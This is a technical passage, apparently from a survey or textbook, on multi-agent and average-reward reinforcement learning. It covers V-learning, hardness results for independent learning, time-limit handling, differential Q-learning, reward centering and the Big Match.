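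In one equilibrium both agents run it gently, in another both run it hard, and in a third each runs it gently with probability 1/3. Over the two steps, the best equilibrium is to run it gently at step 1 and hard at step 2, which gives each agent a total of 5. Agents that didn't know which step they were on and always ran it gently would get only 4 each.

The agents still need a rule for choosing between equilibria. In discounted games with general rewards, this choice prevented convergence because every switch of equilibrium fed back into the estimates. Backward induction avoids this feedback because it fixes the choice at each later step before calculating the earlier ones.

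### Learning an equilibrium with many agents

Backward induction takes polynomial time if it uses a linear program to find a coarse correlated equilibrium at each stage, as in the shortened discounted games described earlier. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* calls this result folklore.

Polynomial time here means polynomial in the size of the game. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state, and the linear program takes as input the agents' rewards for all of them.

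V-learning, an algorithm from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoids listing joint actions. The agents don't know the game, don't communicate during training and don't need to see one another's actions. For every state and step, each agent keeps a value estimate, a count of its visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every estimate starts at the highest possible value, H+1−h. At step h, in state s, each agent does the following:

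1. It draws an action from its current probabilities, then observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds 1 to the visit count t and moves its value estimate to (1−αₜ) Vₕ(s) + αₜ [ r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ ], using H+1−h instead if the result is higher than that.
3. It computes a loss, [ H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′) ] / H, and uses it to update the action probabilities.

The bonus βₜ shrinks as the number of visits grows, so estimates for rarely visited states stay high and the agents are encouraged to explore them. The step size is αₜ = (H+1)/(H+t), which for H = 10 falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. These step sizes give more weight to recent visits, when the estimates for the next step were more accurate.

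V-learning uses an adversarial bandit algorithm for the third part. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a list of actions and receives only the result of the one it chose. "Adversarial" means that its regret stays low no matter how the results change over time. Each agent needs this guarantee because the other agents keep changing their policies.

After K training episodes, the agents play a mixture of the policies they used during training, because their last policies are not the equilibrium. They first draw one of the K episodes at random. At each step, they find the episodes before the drawn one that visited the current state at that same step, draw one of those, and play the policies they had in it. At the next step, they repeat this with the newly drawn episode in place of the previous one.

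All the agents have to draw the same visits, because the equilibrium depends on matching policies from the same moment in training. To do this, they need to share a random seed before they start. They can then act without communicating. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents can draw separately and still play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε after about

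H⁵SA/ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. With ten agents and ten actions each, A is 10, whereas the bound for an earlier centralised method contains the full ten billion. The known lower limit for any method is proportional to H³SA/ε², so V-learning's dependence on the horizon may be improvable. Doubling H multiplies V-learning's bound by 32, or by 8 if we also accept twice the error because the totals are twice as large.

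The mixture also takes a lot of memory. With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, the full record contains up to a billion probabilities per agent.

Later work has improved on V-learning for settings where agents have more information. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) considers games where the other agents affect an agent's immediate reward only through a total, such as total electricity demand. An agent that sees the total and knows its own reward function can work out what each of its actions would have earned at that step. The bound still grows with H⁵, but in a simulated electricity grid, the agents had less to gain by deviating than under earlier methods of this kind.

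*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) assumes that each agent can find out the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of its own actions. When agents update values from the last step to the first, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T. This is much faster than 1/√T, the usual rate for learning against arbitrary opponents.

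### Limits on independent learning

V-learning's guarantee covers the mixture that agents play after training, but not how well they do while learning. In a repeated one-shot game, by contrast, independent learners can make their average regret approach zero as they play.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that this doesn't carry over to Markov games. Unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee both agents vanishing average regret in every two-player game when they randomise independently and their policies depend only on the state and step. This holds even for a central computer that knows the whole game. With three players and a slightly stronger assumption, the result extends to policies that remember the past. V-learning's training policies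 therefore can't have vanishing regret in every game.

They also show, without any assumption about PPAD, that the number of episodes has to grow exponentially with the number of agents when the game is unknown.

The difficulty is that a deviating agent can remember earlier steps. Suppose the agents draw one of 100 past joint policies and play it for the whole episode. An agent that watches the opening moves can often work out which one they drew, then play a best response for the remaining steps. The agent gains from this unless the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute. V-learning avoids the problem by having the agents make a new draw at every step.

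Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, measured each agent's regret only against policies that depend on the current state and step. They reported that if all the agents run the same algorithm and see exact action values, average regret shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T episodes. If the agents instead learn only from the states they visit, and can reach every state often enough, the rate is T^(−1/9). At these rates, reducing average regret by a factor of ten would take 10,000 times as many episodes in the first case and a billion times as many in the second.

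These results may be less general than they appeared. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the work, say its guarantee covers games in which agents affect one another's costs but not the transitions between states. Their own method, described earlier, has no such limit but is very slow for long games. Halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes at H = 10, and 1.3 million times as many at H = 20.

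Games with more structure can be much easier. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies discounted games in which the change in a single shared function approximates how much any agent gains by changing its policy. Independent learners in these games approach a Nash equilibrium, up to an error that depends partly on how good the approximation is.

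### Cooperation before a known end

A known deadline can also prevent cooperation. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly ten rounds, with the usual rewards (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects).

1. In round 10 there is no later round to protect, so both defect, whatever has happened before.
2. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 anyway. Cooperating now can't improve the next round, so both defect.
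3. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round, back to round 1.

Each agent gets 10 instead of the 30 it would get from mutual cooperation. The same argument applies to longer games, even one of 1,000 rounds.

The argument requires both agents to maximise their own total reward and to know exactly when the game ends. Each must also know that the other knows this and will reason the same way in later rounds, even after a surprising move. Longer games require more layers of such knowledge.

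It also requires the single-round game to have only one equilibrium. Suppose we add a third action, quitting, which gives both agents −2 if both quit and −3 if only one does. Both quitting is then also an equilibrium, so the agents can use it as a credible punishment. In a two-round game, they can cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and quit if not. Following this plan gives each agent 3 + 1 = 4, while an agent that defects in round 1 gets 5 − 2 = 3. Cooperation in round 1 is therefore stable even though both agents know when the game ends.

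Against grim trigger, an agent's best response in the ordinary ten-round game is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32 instead of 30. The gain is 2 however long the game is, so mutual grim trigger is an approximate equilibrium for any ε of at least 2. In a 100-round game, 2 is less than 1 per cent of the cooperative total, but an algorithm that guarantees only that level of accuracy might end in either cooperation or defection.

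Exact cooperative equilibria are possible again if the agents can never be sure that a round is the last, because the backward argument then has no starting point. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is always at least 1/2, as calculated earlier. Uncertainty about the length isn't enough if the game has a known maximum length. If both agents know that the game can't go beyond round 100, both will defect in that round if they reach it, and by the backward argument they will also defect in every earlier round.

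Hiding the round number from an agent can have a similar effect. If the agent remembers whether anyone has defected but can't count rounds, it can't save its defection for round 10. Against grim trigger, it must then choose between cooperating throughout, for a return of 30, and defecting from the start, for a return of 14. Randomising doesn't help. However, an agent with a longer memory may learn to count rounds.

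### Mistakes with time limits

Most simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo and colleagues found that popular learning code often handled this limit incorrectly.

When the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise, states that look identical to it have different values, and it learns an average of those values. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the inputs of the PPO algorithm, which improved performance on several of 19 simulated control tasks. Without this input, training with γ = 1 often failed badly. Agents that had it also learned to exploit the deadline. For example, a one-legged robot learned to jump forward and fall just before time ran out, because this increased the distance it travelled.

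That behavior works at the end of a race but is bad for a robot that has to keep going. When the time limit exists only for training, the agent should add the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped. It should use zero for that value only if the task itself has ended.

For example, suppose a robot gets 1 at every step, its surroundings always look the same, and γ is 0.99. The true value is 100. If training stops every 200 steps and the code treats each stop as a real end, one update in 200 ignores the future, and the value settles at

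1 / (1 − 0.99 × 199/200) ≈ 67.

With the correction, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200.

The correct policy depends on the kind of time limit, as an experiment on a small grid shows. Each move gives a reward of -1, the two goals give 50 and 20, and an episode lasts three steps. An agent that could see the time remaining learned to go to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise to stay put. An agent that treated the limit as part of training, and not of the task, learned to go to the goal worth 50. An agent with neither change always went towards the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it.

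The distinction between real endings and time limits is now common in software and research. Rawat calls it the most consequential implementation detail in the field. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correction as standard practice, and *rl-triton* (2026), a package for fast training on graphics processors, handles the two separately. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs each episode past its nominal limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 in size, 459 extra steps keep the missing part of the return below 1.

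Training a language model raises a related problem, because designers usually limit the number of tokens in an answer. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt, so all of them failed equally and the model had nothing to learn from. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3 per cent were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

Sometimes the designer does want the limit to affect behaviour. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives no reward to answers over the limit and gradually lowers the limit so that the model learns to reason more briefly. The limit is then part of the task, so zero is the right value for an answer that exceeds it.

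### Fixed horizons as a way to stabilise learning

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, used fixed horizons to address a different problem, value estimates that grow without limit. This can happen when an agent learns from its own estimates, represents them with a neural network or similar approximation, and uses data from a different policy. Each of these is useful by itself, but together they can create a feedback loop in which errors grow.

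The agent learns H separate value functions. The first predicts the next reward, the second predicts the next two rewards, and so on. Each function learns from the one with the next shorter horizon, and the function for zero steps is always zero. No function learns from itself, so a function's errors can't feed back into its own estimates. The one-step predictions settle first, then the two-step predictions, and so on up to H. V-learning has the same one-way structure, since its estimates at each step depend only on those for the next step.

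The drawback is that the agent has to update H functions at every step. To predict the return of a fixed policy, it can skip most of these updates by adding up n actual rewards at a time. With H = 100 and n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100. An agent that is also improving its policy generally can't skip them, because it needs to know the best action for every horizon.

This method measures the horizon from the agent's current state, so an agent that always acts on the longest horizon has a sliding window. The sliding window is harmless if the designer uses the method to approximate a discounted return and H is large enough. For γ = 0.99, the designer needs 459 value functions to bring the error below 1 per cent of the largest possible value.

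### When a fixed horizon is worth its cost

A fixed horizon suits tasks with a real end that the agents can anticipate, when early and late rewards count equally. Examples include a match, a negotiation with a set number of rounds, and a contract that expires on a known date.

The main drawback is that the agent needs more memory and data. For 20 states and 100 steps, it needs 2,000 values instead of 20. If it keeps a separate table for each step, what it learns about a state at step 5 doesn't improve its estimate for the same state at step 6. A neural network can take the time as an extra input and share what it learns between steps, but it still has to learn how the values change as the end approaches.

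If the rules stay the same throughout, tables numbered by steps *remaining* can be reused for tasks of different lengths. A single agent that has solved a 100-step task already has the tables for a 60-step version. For a longer task, it only needs to add tables for the extra steps.

A warehouse with no closing date has no natural H. Whatever H the designer chooses, the agents may learn to sacrifice rewards beyond step H as they approach it, like the agents that ran their machine hard in its last step. A larger H delays this behaviour but requires more memory and training.

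## Average reward per step

The average reward is the long-run reward per step. In a warehouse with no closing date, the owner may value next year's deliveries as much as this year's and want a high rate of deliveries, which the average reward measures. Every step has the same weight, so the designer doesn't need a discount factor or a horizon, and the average stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

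### A choice between two loops

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses to go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, while going right gives 2 at the end of a five-step loop. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) uses the same task and gives the average rewards per step as 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so the left loop must also take five steps.

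An agent that always goes left has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ⁵). An agent that always goes right has a discounted return of 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵), because its first reward arrives four steps later. Going right is therefore better when 2γ⁴ > 1, that is, when γ > (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841.

| Return | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
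| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |

This result depends on the loops being equally long. If the left loop took only two steps, its average reward would be 0.5 per step, and it would rank higher by this measure as well.

### Differential values

An agent can't choose its next action from the average alone. If it goes left once and right from then on, its average is still 0.4, although it has lost a reward of 1. Learning methods detect that loss with a second quantity, the differential value, which is how much more total reward the agent gets from a state onward than it would by earning the long-run average at every step.

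The agent that always goes right receives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, starting from the choice. Subtracting the average of 0.4 from each gives running totals of −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.6 and 0. These totals repeat forever, so we use their mean, −0.8, as the differential value of the choice state. One step before the payment, the differential value is 0.8. If chance breaks up the regular timing, the running total itself has a limit. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, proves that differential values average zero when we weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there.

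Writing g for the highest average reward and h(s) for the differential value of state s, the average-reward Bellman equation is

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

The equation has no discount factor. At every step, the agent's reward plus the increase in its differential value must equal g. In the choice state, going right gives no reward but raises the differential value from −0.8 to −0.4, an increase of the required 0.4. Going left once and then always right would have a differential value of −1.8 instead of −0.8, so the equation does reflect the lost reward of 1.

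The equation still holds if we add the same constant to every h(s), so it determines only the differences in h between states. An agent needs only those differences to choose its actions.

### Learning the average and the values together

An agent that doesn't know the rewards and transitions has to estimate both g and the values. Differential Q-learning, from Wan and his co-authors, keeps a table Q and a single number ĝ, its estimate of the average. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching s′, the agent computes

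δ = r − ĝ + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ

The first line measures how much better the step turned out than the current estimates implied. The second moves the action's value part of the way towards the new evidence, as ordinary Q-learning does. The third moves ĝ in the same direction, and the constant η sets how fast it moves relative to the values.

Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and η is 0.5. If the agent goes left and gets a reward of 1, δ is 1, so the value of going left rises to 0.1 and ĝ rises to 0.05. If the next reward is 0, δ is −0.05, because the reward is now below the estimated average ĝ.

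Averaging the agent's observed rewards can underestimate g, because a learning agent has to explore. If it goes left half the time, it observes an average of 0.3, while the best policy earns 0.4. The maximum in δ corrects for this, because it values the next state as if the agent will act well from there on.

The third line also keeps the values from drifting. Each change in ĝ is η times the change in a table entry, so ĝ equals η times the sum of all the entries, plus a constant. If the values rise together, ĝ rises too and makes later updates smaller.

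An older method, RVI Q-learning, has no separate estimate ĝ and typically subtracts the current value of one reference state-action pair instead. Wan and colleagues compared the two methods on a queue in which customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 wait for one of ten servers and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting everybody earns about 2.2 per step, and the best policy earns close to 2.7. Over 80,000 steps, both methods typically reached about 2.6. Differential Q-learning learned well across a wide range of settings, but the speed of RVI Q-learning depended strongly on which of 88 possible reference pairs it used. Rarely visited pairs worked badly, and a designer can't easily know in advance which pairs a good policy will visit often.

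### What replaces the contraction

With γ below 1, each sweep of value iteration brings any two value tables closer together. Without γ, they can stay just as far apart. If one table is 5 higher than another in every state, it will still be 5 higher after the sweep.

Tables that differ only by a constant lead to the same actions, so we can measure the distance between tables in a way that ignores constants. The span of the difference between two tables is its largest entry minus its smallest, which is zero if the tables differ only by a constant. The average-reward update never increases this span, and under some conditions it shrinks it. Suppose that, whatever state the agent is in and whatever it does, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that its next state is the loading dock. Then at least 10 per cent of the next-state probability is the same for every state and action, so each sweep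 shrinks the span by at least 10 per cent. Under discounting, the corresponding minimum reduction in distance per sweep is a fraction 1−γ.

Not every task mixes its states like this. When an agent always goes right in the two-loop task, nothing is random, and a full sweep only passes the differences from one state to the next. Learning rules instead move each estimate only part of the way to its new value, which gradually averages these differences out.

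*From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) assumes that the update contracts in span and proves how fast Q-learning then converges. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) instead constructs a modified span in which the update contracts. In its bound, the number of samples needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

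The agent must also be able to get from one part of the task to another. Naik gives the example of two separate loops, one paying 1 per step and the other −1. The average then depends entirely on where the agent starts, so no single g can satisfy the Bellman equation. Theorists use several conditions to exclude such cases:

- *Unichain*: every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever the starting state.
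- *Communicating*: for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.
- *Weakly communicating*: the same, except that there may also be states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

The original proof for differential Q-learning requires a communicating problem whose Bellman equation has a unique solution up to an additive constant. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) extended the result to weakly communicating problems. No broader class would allow an agent to guarantee the best average from a single run, because an agent that can't undo its moves may get stuck in bad states before it learns to avoid them. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, 2024) also covers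 agents that choose between behaviours lasting several steps.

All these proofs concern a single agent with a table of values. When several agents learn, the conditions for these proofs may depend on the other agents' policies. If one robot can reach the loading dock only while another holds a door open, the dock becomes unreachable once the second robot learns to do something else.

### Is discounted control an optimisation problem?

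Naik, Shariff and their co-authors recommend the average. They also argue that for tasks that never end, maximising discounted return isn't a well-defined problem once the agent uses a neural network or another approximation.

The argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which requires the highest value in *every* state. If the policy is stored as a table with an action for each state, an optimal one always exists. An approximation may be unable to represent it, so the designer wants the best policy the approximation can represent. But one of these policies may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

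For example, suppose an agent can't tell state X from state Y, so it must take the same action in both. Action A pays 3 in X and nothing in Y, while action B pays nothing in X and 2 in Y. After either action, the next state is X or Y with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, the values are

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 1 | 3 | 1 |

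Neither policy is better in both states, so the usual definition can't rank them. Randomising between A and B doesn't help, because increasing the probability of A always raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y.

To rank the policies, we need to combine their values into one number. A natural way is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. Here that share is one half for each state, so A scores 3 and B scores 2. These scores are exactly the average rewards divided by 1−γ, and the same identity holds in general:

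Σ d(s) V(s) = g/(1−γ),

where d(s) is the long-run share of time in state s under the policy, and V(s) and g are that policy's discounted value and average reward. If we draw the first state from d, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is g at every step and the discounted sum is g + γg + γ²g + …. For any γ, this score ranks policies by their average reward. Naik and his co-authors conclude that the designer might as well maximise the average directly.

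The identity is correct, but it doesn't mean that ordinary discounted algorithms maximise the average. Q-learning maximises discounted return from the current state, so in the two-loop task it goes left for any γ below 0.841. The weighted score would still favour going right at those values of γ, because it also counts the states just before the reward of 2, where an agent that goes right spends some of its time.

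Another way to combine the values is to weight them by how likely the agent is to start in each state. Policy B is better if the agent always starts in Y, and policy A is better if it starts in X or Y with equal probability. The paper's title is too strong, because each policy has a single expected discounted return for a given starting distribution, and maximising that number is an ordinary optimisation problem, with or without a neural network.

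Naik and colleagues consider this objective but reject it because a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again, and they think it makes no sense to judge its whole life by what it earned soon after the start. This is a good reason for the owner of a permanent warehouse to avoid the objective, but a poor one if γ reflects an interest rate or a real chance of stopping, because the task itself then makes early rewards matter more.

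A defender of discounting can also point out that the conflict between states may disappear when γ is high. In the example, A becomes better from both X and Y once γ exceeds 0.8. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, with finitely many states and actions, a single agent's best policy stops changing once γ exceeds a critical value. In the two-loop task, this value is 0.841. A policy that is optimal from every state for every γ above the critical value is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the highest average reward.

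Naik and his co-authors reply that the designer doesn't know the critical value and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. The critical value can be very high. Suppose two loops each take 100 steps, and one gives a reward of 1 at the start while the other gives 1.01 at the end. A discounting agent chooses the better loop only if γ exceeds about 0.9999. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 10,000 steps, which the agent needs because the better loop's reward is only 1% larger.

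In *Feasible $Q$-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) raise γ gradually during learning, so their method doesn't need the critical value or any other advance knowledge of the task. However, the number of samples it needs to guarantee an almost optimal policy grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many. The method also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state.

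### Losses that an average ignores

A loss that stops growing doesn't affect the long-run average, because its share per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps increases. A policy that does nothing for a million steps and then works perfectly therefore has the best possible average. So does one that first destroys half the stock, provided that the warehouse later runs as well as it would have otherwise.

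If permanent damage lowers every later reward, the average reward reflects the full loss, while a discounting agent gives little weight to the distant part of it. Naik gives the example of a Mars rover that hits a rock and has to work with a broken sensor from then on.

A designer who cares about finite losses can compare policies by average reward first and then break ties with a stricter test. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of such tests, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. Among the policies with the highest average, the second test keeps those with the highest differential values. This excludes the policy that idles for a million steps, because its differential value at the start is lower by the total reward it missed while idling.

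Even this can leave ties. If one policy gets a reward of 2 now and another gets 1 now and 1 at the next step, and both then earn nothing, their averages and differential values are the same. A third test ranks the policy with the earlier reward higher. With finitely many states, the series ends after finitely many tests, and the policies that pass all of them are the Blackwell-optimal ones. Maximizing the discounted return with a single discount factor above the critical value therefore gives a policy that passes every test. But Dewanto and Gallagher warn that if γ is extremely close to 1, rounding errors can hide the small differences that the later tests depend on.

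For tasks that end, average reward alone can't show which policy is better. If the agent earns nothing after reaching its goal, every policy that reaches it has a long-run average of zero, however quickly or badly it got there. Sridhar Mahadevan's 1996 survey *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* found that several algorithms could provably find policies with the highest average, but none could reliably identify which of these policies also earned the most on the way to a goal.

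### Reward centering

Designers can also use the average to improve discounted learning. For any policy, the discounted value of a state is

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but it can be much larger than the rest. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one of its three moves, for an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These differ by at most about 2, but a learner has to get all of them up to about 100 before the differences become reliable.

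Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. With this change, the three values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. For agents that explore, the method updates the estimate with δ, as differential Q-learning does. The two methods are the same at γ = 1.

They tested centering with Q-learning on the queue described above. The table shows the typical size of the learned values near the end of training.

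| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

Ordinary Q-learning got worse at high discount factors, while the centered version matched or beat it at every γ tested. Centering also made learning insensitive to a constant added to all the rewards. Adding 8 to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward, but it noticeably changed how ordinary Q-learning performed. Centering had similar benefits with neural networks, for example in keeping a pendulum upright.

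These results weaken the objection that discounted methods become unusable near γ = 1. The discount factor must still be above the critical value, but the results make it safer to choose a very high one.

Centering rewards can change which policies are best in a task that ends. In a maze with a reward of −1 for every step, the best policy is to leave as fast as possible. After centering, every reward is zero, so all policies have the same return.

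*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several deep learning algorithms on tasks that don't end. Centering improved or maintained the performance of all of them, and in one set of simulated robot tests it raised reward per step by an average of about 11 per cent. Other deep methods maximise the average directly. One is Yukinari Hisaki and Isao Ono's RVI-SAC (2024), which they applied to simulated robots that can fall over. It penalises the agent each time it falls and has to restart, which turns a series of episodes into one endless task. RVI-SAC performed about as well as established discounted methods.

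### Repeated games without discounting

With several agents, replacing the discounted return with the average reward changes which threats are credible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used throughout, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3 per step and mutual defection gives 1, so grim trigger sustains cooperation easily. An agent that defects once gains an extra 2 immediately, but this adds nothing to its average, while the permanent punishment lowers its average from 3 to 1.

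Punishing others for a limited time doesn't reduce an agent's long-run average reward. The incumbent firm discussed earlier would therefore fight a price war of any finite length if doing so eventually kept other firms out, so threats that an impatient firm would never carry out become credible.

But the average can also penalize defection too little. As calculated earlier, a single round of mutual defection is too weak a punishment at any discount factor below 1. Under the average, an agent that faces only this punishment and defects at every opportunity alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of exactly 3, the same as if it had cooperated. Even an agent that defects a thousand times and then cooperates forever has the same average as one that always cooperated.

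### The Big Match

For one agent, a policy that is optimal for all sufficiently high γ also has the best average. In games, patient agents can instead approach a policy that guarantees nothing. The standard example is the Big Match, a zero-sum game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step agent 2 plays 0 or 1, and agent 1 decides at the same moment whether to continue or stop. Agent 1 receives

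| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 continues | 1 now, and the game goes on | 0 now, and the game goes on |
| Agent 1 stops | 0 at every step from now on | 1 at every step from now on |

Agent 1 wants to stop at a moment when agent 2 plays 1, but it has only one attempt.

With discounting, Shapley's method solves the game. We again scale returns by (1−γ). Let v be the value of the game and x the probability that agent 1 stops at each step. Its expected return is

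(1−x)(1−γ+γv) if agent 2 plays 0 now, and

(1−x)γv + x if agent 2 plays 1 now.

Agent 1's best x makes the two equal, which gives

x = (1−γ)/(2−γ) and v = 1/2.

The value is 1/2 for every discount factor γ, but agent 1 stops less often as γ rises. Its chance of stopping at each step is 9 per cent at γ = 0.9, 1 per cent at 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at 0.999. In the limit as γ approaches 1, it never stops, so agent 2 can play 1 forever and leave agent 1 with nothing.

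No other stationary policy earns a higher average reward. If agent 1 stops with any fixed positive probability at each step, agent 2 can play 0 forever. Agent 1 is then certain to stop eventually, and because agent 2 is playing 0 when that happens, agent 1 gets 0 from then on.

Agent 1 also does badly if its chance of stopping depends only on the step number. There is some step by which it has almost certainly stopped, or after which it is very unlikely to stop if it hasn't already. Agent 2 can play 0 until that step and 1 afterwards, which again holds agent 1's average close to zero.

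Agent 1 has to react to what agent 2 has done. Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way to do this in 1968. Let k be the number of times agent 2 has played 0 so far, minus the number of times it has played 1. Agent 1 picks a whole number N at the start and stops at each step with probability

1/(k+N+1)².

If agent 2 mostly plays 0, agent 1 earns well by continuing, so k rises and agent 1 becomes less likely to stop. If agent 2 mostly plays 1, k falls and agent 1 becomes more likely to stop, which is now the right move. This policy guarantees an average of at least N/(2(N+1)), or 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every step, so the game's value under average reward is also 1/2. Agent 1 can guarantee an average arbitrarily close to 1/2, but no policy guarantees exactly 1/2.

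Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has an average-reward value, which equals the limit of the discounted values as γ approaches 1. A designer can therefore safely use a high discount factor to estimate the long-run value of a zero-sum game, but the policy computed with that discount factor may still fail if the game continues well beyond the effective horizon. In Mertens and Neyman's proof, a player uses the optimal policy of a discounted game but keeps adjusting γ according to how well it has done so far.

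General-sum games are harder still. In 1986 Sylvain Sorin constructed a variant of the Big Match in which even the equilibrium payoffs under discounting do not approach those of any undiscounted equilibrium as γ approaches 1. In 1999 Eilon Solan proved that three-player games in which the state changes at most once, as in the Big Match, have approximate equilibria without discounting, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Nicolas Vieille proved the same for all two-player games in 2000. Whether such equilibria always exist with three or more players was still unknown in the early 2020s. With discounting, a stationary equilibrium exists for any number of players, which is a substantial mathematical advantage of γ below 1.

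### Learning in average-reward games

The Big Match is difficult because one move can fix all later rewards. The average reward is much easier to work with if no move can permanently cut the agents off from part of the game. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, study how far this helps when the agents are also unsure of their model of the environment. Each agent maximises its average reward under the worst transition probabilities within some range.

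This caution makes even zero-sum games general-sum, because the two agents guard against different worst cases. Roch and Wang construct a three-state, two-action game that has no stationary equilibrium. But they prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if every joint policy keeps returning to every state under all the transition probabilities the agents consider possible, and extend the result to weakly communicating games. Equilibria of the discounted game then approximate those of the average-reward game when γ is high enough.

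They also give two algorithms. The first repeatedly solves one-shot games, like Nash-Q, and needs extra assumptions to converge. The second reduces an error similar to δ step by step, and needs neither those assumptions nor a separate method for solving one-shot games. However, the proof shows only that the second algorithm converges to a point where small changes no longer reduce the error, and that point may not be an equilibrium.

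A team can avoid the question of equilibrium by maximising a common average. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues did this in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018). Their agents all see the state and the joint action, but each sees only its own rewards and can talk only to its neighbours in a network. The goal is the highest long-run average of all the agents' rewards together. At each step, every agent

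1. updates its estimate of its own average reward and computes its own δ;
2. uses δ to adjust its estimate of the team's values;
3. changes its policy in the direction that those values favour;
4. replaces its value estimate with a weighted mean of its own and its neighbours'.

The last step spreads information about rewards through the network without any agent revealing its own reward. An agent can therefore learn to take an action that lowers its own reward by 1 but raises a distant teammate's by 3. The researchers proved that the method converges if the value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, which excludes most neural networks. The method also assumes that all agents work toward the team's success, so it doesn't apply to competing firms.

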